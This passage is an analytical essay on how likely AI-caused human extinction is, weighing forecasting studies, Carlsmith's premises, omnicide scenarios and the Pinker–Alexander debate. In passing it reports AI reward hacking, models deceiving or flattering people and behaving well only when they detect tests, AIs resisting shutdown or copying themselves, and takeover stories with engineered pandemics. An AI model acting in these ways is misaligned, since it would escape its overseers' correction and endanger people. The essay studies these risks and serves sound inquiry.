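However, it's a good objection to near-certainty, because anyone who knows enough about AI to be nearly certain of extinction should also be able to make some unusual predictions that come true earlier. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where in the sky to look for it next week. Defenders of Yudkowsky's position reply that an ending can be easier to predict than the route to it. For example, we can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict its moves. But we can predict this because such programs have already won many games, and there is no similar record of conflicts between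 a superintelligence and humanity.

The objection is weaker against Hubinger, because someone can arrive at 10% without a theory of superintelligence's motives if they don't know how it would behave.

### How the early predictions turned out

Yudkowsky's record of specific predictions is poor. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". According to Barnett and colleagues, he and Soares also failed to anticipate both language models and how easy it would be to make AI with today's abilities friendly.

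Reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, is the most familiar of the misbehaviours in today's models that some people credit MIRI with predicting. It gives little extra support to MIRI's theory of extinction, because people who had no such theory already knew about the problem. A commenter on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay traces it to experiments from before MIRI existed. In 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

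People with similar fears, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, have better records, but mostly for predicting what AI can do.

Failed predictions are a reason to trust the forecaster less, but they don't show that the danger is small. Shariatmadari observes that "a serial doom-monger" can still be right. Past false alarms are especially poor evidence when a hazard becomes more likely over time. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of dementia in an elderly president. Critics may warn of it for years before it is true, and people then stop listening, even though the chance that it has newly begun is about 4% every year. Doctors know that figure from many other patients, whereas for AI, the claim that the hazard is growing is itself disputed.

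### The search for a test both sides accept

People who disagree can look for new predictions together instead of arguing about old ones. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project with this aim, an adversarial collaboration with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

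The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that would resolve by 2030. The participants made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising, then spent about an hour each on four of them. For each crux, they estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if it did. Existential catastrophes included extinction and a collapse of population or output lasting at least a million years.

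Reports of the study quote medians from either its start or its end. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The calculations about cruxes use a gap of 22.7 percentage points. This differs from the gap between the group medians because Rosenberg and colleagues paired individual sceptics with individual concerned participants and reported the median gap across the pairs.

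The question expected to narrow that gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

One reason for this small effect is that a catastrophe could still happen in the 70 years after 2030. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how far they can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

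There is also a mathematical reason why two people can rarely expect one answer to bring their forecasts closer. Suppose a concerned person and a sceptic both give a crux a 50% chance of happening. The concerned person's estimate of extinction risk will move from 20% to 30% if the crux happens and to 10% if it doesn't, while the sceptic's will hardly change. The gap is equally likely to grow or shrink by about 10 points, so the average change is zero. They can expect to end up closer only if they also disagree about how likely the crux is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

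The participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. When a question describes an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may imagine it holding off a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a harmless incident that barely meets the definition. They would then disagree about the result for the same reason as Alice and Ben.

The 5% is an average, so a rare answer could still change someone's mind. For at least half the participants in each group, some question was at least 5 to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a person who puts the risk at 25% and considers a question about an event with a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, the person's estimate of the risk falls to about 6%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to about 30%.

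The groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have noticed something new, but it could also stop a group from correcting a shared mistake.

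It is not unusual for participants in adversarial collaborations to change their beliefs little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participating scholars described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and most of the others called it complicated.

### Conditional trees

In May 2022, the institute also began a separate project to find informative questions, using a method called conditional trees. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. An interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. The interviewer could then ask what to watch for next, assuming that event had happened. The answers form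 a tree in which each branch is a possible course of events with its own estimate of the probability of extinction.

The first three questions in one such tree might be whether AI systems have deprived many people of money, votes or free movement by 2030, whether developers have had to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050, and whether anyone has built an aligned AGI by 2070.

The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of whether AI will cause extinction. Each question was scored by how much the forecasters expected its answer to change their view, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood, so a question scored badly if it asked about an event that would greatly change their view but that they thought almost certainly wouldn't happen. The table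 gives each score as a share of what the forecasters would learn from being told for certain whether AI causes extinction.

| Question | Deadline | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's assets, votes or freedom of movement | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI | 2030 | 1.68% |
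| Developers must disable an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

The best of ten popular AI questions from existing forecasting sites scored 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. That is a real improvement, although the sites choose questions for other reasons. The popular questions were more often about how fast AI is advancing, and less often about alignment or actual harm, than the interview questions were.

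The top question is also discouraging because its answer would be most informative after AI had killed many people. Even then, forecasters would on average have learned about a sixteenth of what they wanted to know.

The ranking is rough because it comes from only eight forecasters, who sometimes answered very quickly. The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually will. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030.

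### What fast progress supports

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Present evidence bears on all three, though some of it bears on only one.

AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, especially in mathematics. This makes it more probable that superintelligence will arrive soon, which matters a lot for Hubinger's estimate because his period ends in 2036. It matters less for estimates that run to 2100. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

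The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities and that many tasks would still need people. These sceptics would learn more from robots that can build and repair other robots than from another mathematical proof.

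We would also expect fast progress in mathematics whether or not people will be able to control superintelligence, so that progress has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on the question of control.

### What misbehaviour supports

Cases of AI models deceiving, cheating or flattering people support the claim that developers can't yet reliably produce the behaviour they want, which is an important step in the argument for predicting extinction. But we would also expect such cases if they were ordinary faults that engineers will gradually repair, so their existence alone doesn't favour either view by much.

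The trend across models is more informative. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, observed problems and corrected them. This supports the sceptical view, at least for models that people can still correct. The evidence would be stronger if fixes made for one situation also worked in new ones.

Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety when an AI model can recognise a test. Anthropic told investors that its models' awareness of being monitored makes their safety harder to assess. A dangerous model that always behaves well under observation would be as likely to pass as a safe one, so a pass would not help distinguish between them.

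Bad behaviour in staged tests is limited evidence because testers often build a scenario to bring it out, and the model may only be continuing a familiar story about a rebellious machine. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay complains that critics dismiss such tests as artificial when the tests are only meant to show that the behaviour is plausible. Staged tests can show that, but they don't measure how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use.

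Barnett and colleagues find it reassuring that the misbehaviour is humanlike, but S.K. doubts that this makes AI safe. If AI has human drives, aligning it may be no easier than stopping Germans from supporting the Nazis would have been. Even so, lying or scheming in a test doesn't show that an AI has a lasting goal, or that it could defeat people who try to stop it.

### What real incidents support

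Incidents outside planned tests can address the complaint that test scenarios are artificial, but important details are often missing from the headlines. For any break-in involving AI, such as the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, we need to know who chose the target. The case is mainly evidence about misuse if a criminal directed the AI, but it is evidence about whether operators can control AI if the AI chose the target against their wishes.

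What happened once people noticed also matters. An AI that copied itself elsewhere and keeps working against attempts to remove it has shown one of the abilities in the METR crux, while one that stops when its operator cuts off access has caused a security problem. McCaslin and colleagues set a similar threshold in their question about power-seeking. To meet it, an AI must do something like infiltrate key systems or gain control of weapons, and its developers must then attempt to disable it at a cost of more than $5 million.

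An incident that met this threshold would still leave most of the steps to extinction untested. The AI would also have to overcome a response from governments, operate without human workers and reach people in remote places. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration emphasised how many such steps there are, so most of them might raise their estimates after a serious incident and remain far below 10%.

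### What the response of institutions supports

How governments and companies react affects every later step. Rosenberg and colleagues list society's expected response as one of the main causes of disagreement between the two groups. It was also the most common reason for lowering an estimate. Six concerned participants became less worried during the study, and three of them credited how policymakers and the public reacted after OpenAI released GPT-4. One lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because so many leading figures had signed a public statement.

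That participant may have moved too far, because statements are easy to make. In the autumn of 2026, politicians called for a treaty and a pause, and scientists asked for a global body to contain AI. These calls show that the warnings have reached people with power. But we would expect public alarm whether the world goes on to control AI or acts too late.

Actions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence. If a government made a company hold back a finished model, and rival companies and countries did the same, that would be strong evidence that the world can coordinate. It should lower almost anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction, though it wouldn't show whether the model was dangerous.

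## Can argument and precedent stand in for data?

Nobody has data on superintelligence, so people who estimate the chance of extinction mostly reason from premises or from precedents. A careful argument can show which beliefs an estimate depends on and expose some overconfident ones. It can't determine the probability, because small differences in judgement multiply from one premise to the next. Precedents can't determine it either, because each side can find one that supports its view.

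### Carlsmith's six premises

One way to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event is to split it into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It covers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

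Carlsmith's six premises together imply that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The outer columns, which are not Carlsmith's, lower or raise the probabilities of the first five premises by 15 percentage points.

| Premise | 15 points lower | Carlsmith | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 50% | 65% | 80% |
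| They have strong incentives to build it | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Some AI in use does seek power in this way and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| This goes on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
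| All six | 1% | 5% | 17% |

Carlsmith's own result comes from

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Few people could confidently assign a premise about the year 2070 a probability of 40% rather than 25% or 55%, yet differences of that size change the result eighteenfold. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high figures, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but he did not say in his note which premises he had changed his mind about.

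The list is more useful for locating disagreements. Even if AI progress since 2021 has made the first two premises certain, the result rises only to about 10% when the other estimates stay the same, so anyone whose estimate is much higher must also disagree with Carlsmith about control. In giving the third premise 40%, he weighed the fact that developers select AI systems for good performance without directly controlling their goals against the possibility that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He was also unsure about the fifth premise, because $1 trillion of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost and is very far from the defeat of humanity.

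The last of the six premises, at 95%, is that losing power would ruin humanity's prospects. None of the six is about whether anyone dies, so an estimate of extinction needs a seventh. If there is a one-in-four chance that everyone dies after a takeover, as Greenblatt estimates, Carlsmith's 5% becomes about 1.3%.

### Long chains and missing routes

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker complains in remarks posted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) that people worried about AI lay out a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a conclusion as likely because each step sounds plausible. Carlsmith avoids that mistake by multiplying the probabilities he assigns to the steps.

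But multiplying probabilities can also make any conclusion look unlikely. If someone, out of ordinary caution, never gives a premise more than 80%, an argument with 10 premises comes out at 11% at most, and one with 20 premises at about 1% at most. Carlsmith mentions this worry, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy".

It is also hard to imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true. By the time AI had caused $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, governments and companies would probably have ignored or mishandled several warnings. In that world, they would be more likely to fail again than they seem today. Someone who forgets this will assign too low a probability to the later premises.

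As a check, Carlsmith reduced his argument to three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The agreement is only slightly reassuring, because he was trying to keep his figures consistent and, as he admits, had got used to thinking in six steps. Short arguments also have a problem, since a phrase like "AI escapes control" can hide many steps that all have to happen.

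In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) avoids a long chain of argument by trying to prove less. He argues that if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade we will develop a technology we can't be confident of surviving, the risk deserves urgent research and precautions. This is hard to reject, but it supports a policy rather than an estimate of the risk. If "can't be confident" means a 5% chance that we don't survive, the risk for the decade is only 0.05% (1% × 5%), and Chappell's argument would still apply.

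A chain of premises can also give too low a figure because it covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit his premises. His estimate also excludes catastrophes caused by people misusing AI or by AI that isn't seeking power.

Adding more routes to extinction raises the total probability. Five independent routes with a 2% chance each give a total of nearly 10%, and ten give 18%. If every route on a list gets at least a token 2%, the total depends on how finely the author divides them. An author can therefore raise the estimate by adding routes as easily as they can lower it by adding premises.

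### What would it take to kill everyone?

The fullest list of routes comes from Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote it for people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask how. Omnicide is their word for the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort such events by who, if anyone, intended to kill, and tell a story for each case:

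- Nobody intends it. Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining people starve.
- States intend it. Governments program fleets of drones to strike back automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and one retaliation sets off the next until there is a world war.
- An institution intends it. A robotics company at war with governments releases deadly pathogens, after developing a vaccine for its own staff.
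- Individuals intend it. People who want humanity gone practise with AI in simulated worlds until their plan works, then carry it out.
- AI intends it. An AI that runs a social media service bribes and frightens an engineer into handing over a more general system. The two take control, and later use people as raw material.

The five headings cover every possible case, but that doesn't show how likely any of them is, and Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. The stories do show how much Carlsmith's premises leave out, since people do the intentional killing in three of the five. They are weakest at the end, in explaining how a disaster that kills most people goes on to kill everyone, as extinction requires. In the company's story, for example, most humans die, but Critch and Tsimerman don't say what happens to the staff, who have a vaccine.

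*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Michael Vermeer, concentrates on that step. He and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation that has studied nuclear war since the Cold War, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They examined only whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, and set aside whether it would want to.

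They found that nuclear weapons would probably not cause extinction. Even if AI set off all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't cover all the usable farmland. Disease worried them more. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But they concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that kills nearly 100%, and that AI could be used to spread it.

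To bring the population below 5,000, the threshold in the 2022 tournament, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of people. This is a strong argument against treating a pandemic or nuclear war as equivalent to extinction. It applies less to an opponent that keeps hunting survivors after the first attack, and it doesn't address Greenblatt's main worry, industrial expansion by AI. Vermeer himself concludes that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible.

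### When the argument itself may be wrong

A reader might take Vermeer's findings further than he does and put the chance of extinction at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why an argument can hardly ever justify so small a number. The argument gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

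Suppose a report gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed. If the chance of disaster given such a flaw is also one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the overall risk. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, which hardly affects the total.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954, American bomb designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

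Their main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for an American collider took about 30 steps to conclude that one such risk was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had just a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, spoke of even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to believe that any human argument is that reliable.

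The same reasoning applies to AI. A sceptic might put the chance of extinction at one in a million because today's methods can't produce AI with goals of its own. If there is a 5% chance that this claim about today's methods is wrong, and a 2% chance of extinction in that case, the sceptic's estimate should be about 0.1%. Allowing for error also lowers estimates that are close to 100%. Someone whose argument makes them 99% sure of extinction, but who sees a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% chance of extinction if it is, should say 80%.

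Estimates in the middle change much less. If Hubinger's 10% depended on an argument with a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if the argument were flawed, he would only need to lower his estimate to 9.1%. This kind of correction therefore can't settle whether the risk is 1% or 10%, which is much of what is in dispute.

It also requires a guess about the risk if the argument fails, and there may be nothing to base that guess on. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real. The American collider had been running for five years when two researchers pointed out a gap in the reasoning, and their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues also consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Since nobody can describe how it would, not dropping the pencil seems just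 as dangerous. Superintelligence is different because people have described ways it could kill everyone, but that alone isn't enough to decide whether to put the risk if a safety argument fails at 2% or 0.002%.

A sceptic can do better by offering several arguments, each of which still works if the others fail. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, lists four. Scientific barriers may prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, or a ban on research may do so. If AI does become that powerful, its goals may not lead it to destroy humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would.

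Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so this reverses Carlsmith's method. If each story has a 50% chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is 66%. People who avoid high probabilities will therefore get a higher chance of destruction from these stories than from Carlsmith's premises. The stories are also unlikely to fail independently. A sudden advance that overcame the scientific barriers might also leave no time for a ban and help AI evade its overseers.

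### Which precedent applies?

People who distrust long arguments often look for similar cases in the past, but it is hard to decide which cases are similar. The choice of these cases, called a reference class, can determine the answer before anyone has looked at AI.

Many people who are worried about AI compare it to a more capable species. They argue that the future of chimpanzees depends on humans because humans are more intelligent, so we should be careful about building something more intelligent than ourselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees had no part in designing humans, whereas people will control much of how they build AI. His third premise concerns whether they will control enough of it.

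Sceptics compare AI to other technologies, which societies can limit even when they have reasons to use them. Carlsmith gives some good examples: nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have refrained from cloning humans. However, he also sees an important difference. Radioactive waste is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up, as an AI might. Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool will consider this difference unimportant, so the comparison persuades mainly people who already hold that view.

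Others choose the broadest class of all. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the base rate of human extinction is zero, then concedes that this is only mild comfort. A record of zero can support very different estimates. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a chance from a few cases, is

(disasters + 1) / (cases + 2).

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces popular predictions that technology would destroy civilisation back to the First World War. These predictions are one possible set of cases, with at least eight feared causes: bombers and other new weapons, nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. The table applies Laplace's rule to this set and two others.

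| Reference class | Cases | Disasters | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries since our species appeared | about 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Popular fears of technological doom | 8 | 0 | 10% |
| Other human species alive when ours spread across the world | at least 3 | all | 80% or more |

The 10% matches Hubinger's figure only by coincidence, and none of these numbers is a usable estimate. The rule assumes that every case is a fair test of the next one, which is what people dispute. Researchers also disagree about how far our ancestors caused the other human species to disappear. But the calculation shows that the evidence adds little once someone has chosen the reference class. A reader who accepts one row has already accepted that superintelligence is like an ordinary century, an overblown fear or a rival species.

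### What past false alarms show

According to Palladium, the fear that new weapons would end civilisation suddenly appeared everywhere after the First World War, even in a book about the history of metals. In a 1932 debate on disarmament, Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. He was right that bombers would destroy cities, but civilisation survived. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century.

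In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of a bomb designed to spread long-lasting radioactive fallout. In the 1980s the main fear became nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sunlight. *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation within a decade, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned of exhausted resources. Palladium observes that when one mechanism lost support, people often adopted another and kept the conclusion. The writer Andrew Doyle recalls an even bolder prediction from Guy McPherson, an ecology professor, that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026.

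This history shows that intelligent, well-informed people can be sincerely convinced that the end is near, that the belief can spread far beyond those who understand the reasons for it, and that it can outlast any particular reason. But we would expect these past false alarms whether or not superintelligence is dangerous, so they are very weak evidence about the danger. Palladium also distinguishes alarm from danger and says that we need to judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

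Some of the alarms may not have been false. Nobody has fought the large nuclear war that would test the theory of nuclear winter. Wealthy countries solved much of their pollution problem with new technology and laws that required companies to use it. The warnings may have helped bring about those laws, and a warning that helps prevent harm can look mistaken afterwards.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) thinks the alarm about AI differs from earlier ones because sceptics said what would change their minds. Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed that before AI took over the world, we would see AI agents break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and see AI solve famous mathematical problems. He thinks these warning signs have now appeared, and he objects to people who respond by demanding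 a new one each time.

This is a strong reply to anyone who named those signs and now ignores them. But a sign can appear without the thing it warns of, just as most people with a cough don't have pneumonia. People said these signs would come before a takeover, but they could also come before decades of useful and sometimes dangerous AI that never takes over.

In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, also tried to answer the question "haven't we heard this before?" In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, which introduces their letter to the society's president, Green (2026) argues that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with AI companies.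 Excluding people with such ties makes the letter hard to dismiss as marketing. However, AI's fast progress in mathematics is weak evidence about whether people can control it.

### Gowers reconsiders

Gowers is frank about how he came to take the question seriously. He had always worried more about climate change, and part of him had resisted thinking about extinction from AI because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. He compares this to his decision years ago not to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, after someone told him nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

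He now describes his earlier objections as "layer-1" arguments, the ones that occur to people when they first think about a subject. The next layer is the standard replies, followed by replies to those replies. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument then was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us, and that it wasn't clear AI could have any.

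The best reply is that an AI can be dangerous without wanting anything in the human sense. Carlsmith's argument requires only that a system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of an objective. A chess program will take your queen without feeling any desire to win. A defender of Gowers's old argument could answer that a chess program has one fixed goal, while a chatbot may behave as if it had different goals in different conversations. The question is then whether future AI will pursue the same goals consistently over a long time, and researchers can at least look for evidence about that.

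Gowers moved from dismissing the risk to being unsure about it. He joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute that Tsimerman was founding, but says he did so because he doesn't know how worried to be, and he doesn't try to persuade readers of any particular view. His change of mind suggests that the obvious objections are weaker than they seem to someone who hasn't heard the replies. It isn't evidence that the replies are right, because people who stop reading partway through a debate tend to agree with whichever side they read last.

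His reluctance to look also shows that personal bias can work in either direction. Carlsmith admits to the opposite problem, since most of the friends and colleagues he discusses AI risk with were already concerned about it.

### Pinker and Alexander

The autumn's most prominent argument began on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander posted on X challenging Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates reward clever retorts rather than truth, and the two exchanged long essays instead. They disagree mainly about what intelligence is and what it can do.

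Pinker argues that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extended from animals through humans to an all-knowing superintelligence. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just below the human level.

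He adds that abilities tend to go together. Psychologists have found that animals that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and AI models that are better at translating are usually also better at writing poems and forecasting. Alexander also says that in 2022 Pinker guessed larger models would keep failing at simple sums, and the next one could do them. People who cite doomsayers' failed predictions should apply the same standard to sceptics who have repeatedly predicted that AI was about to reach its limits.

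Alexander is more convincing than Pinker on whether AI will become more capable than people. But Pinker is right that an AI would need experiments. It could not work out by reasoning alone which combination of pathogens would kill everyone, and the tests would take time and might reveal its plan. This makes the fastest and most certain extinction scenarios less plausible, but it doesn't rule out those in which the AI acts slowly or already runs the laboratories.

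Pinker also calls most doom scenarios preposterous, including one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses our bodies as raw material. Critch and Tsimerman end one of their stories in much the same way, so he is attacking a position that some people hold. But Carlsmith notes that an AI might harm people even if it had no use for the atoms in their bodies, simply because they were trying to stop it or competing with it for resources.

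In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) discussed the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped to write. In it, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons, waits until nearly everyone has caught them, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker is right to doubt that events will follow this script, since each added detail makes it more vivid but less likely, though a forecast of extinction doesn't depend on one script. Pinker also points out that 2027, the year the scenario's authors had considered most likely, was only about six weeks away, but the scenario places the killing in mid-2030.

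He reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Neither essay's argument about intelligence leads to such a figure. Alexander's reply supports the premise that AI will surpass people, but to reach his estimate he would also need premises about AI's goals and our defences. Pinker's objections would lower the estimate, but they don't show by how much. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, notes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. They may therefore disagree less about policy than about extinction.

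### Does useful power lead to takeover?

Pinker has long mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that he had missed the real argument, which is that power is useful for almost any goal. They are right, but the argument may prove less than they think.

The philosopher David Thorstad, a persistent critic of high estimates of existential risk, separates two claims in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The first is that many intelligent agents would find some power useful. The second is that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. Similarly, nearly every company wants money, but very few rob banks to get it. Warnings of extinction depend on the second claim, and Thorstad argues that the mathematical results people cite for it don't establish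 it.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* questions whether AI that improves itself would keep accelerating, because improvements tend to become harder to find and one slow part of the process can hold up the rest. This objection matters a great deal for anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly, but less for Carlsmith, who says he puts less emphasis than some on rapid self-improvement.

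Carlsmith could answer the objection about power by pointing out that he never said he had proved the stronger claim. He gives 40% to the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build, and he expects many attempts by AI to gain power to fail. AI could have a 5% chance of seizing control even if no one can prove that it will. Thorstad can reply that the same is true of countless other imaginable disasters, and that we don't give each of them 5%. He thinks the probability of something as extraordinary as human extinction should start very low and rise only with strong evidence. Carlsmith starts from the thought that creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves is dangerous. They are choosing different reference classes, and neither can show that the other's is wrong.

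## Should the risk be stated as a probability at all?

Since neither argument nor precedent settles how likely extinction is, some critics conclude that governments should ignore estimates of its probability. Others would keep the estimates but report separately how much evidence supports them. Stating a probability makes disagreements easier to see, but it can also make a guess look like a measurement. Governments can settle many questions about AI without agreeing on a probability, though probably not whether to halt its development.

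### The case for ignoring the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. People would ask for their evidence, because a number alone is no reason to believe a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of these works for extinction from AI.

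One way to justify a probability is to point to similar past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar, which is good enough for setting prices. For AI, the past cases people have used include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

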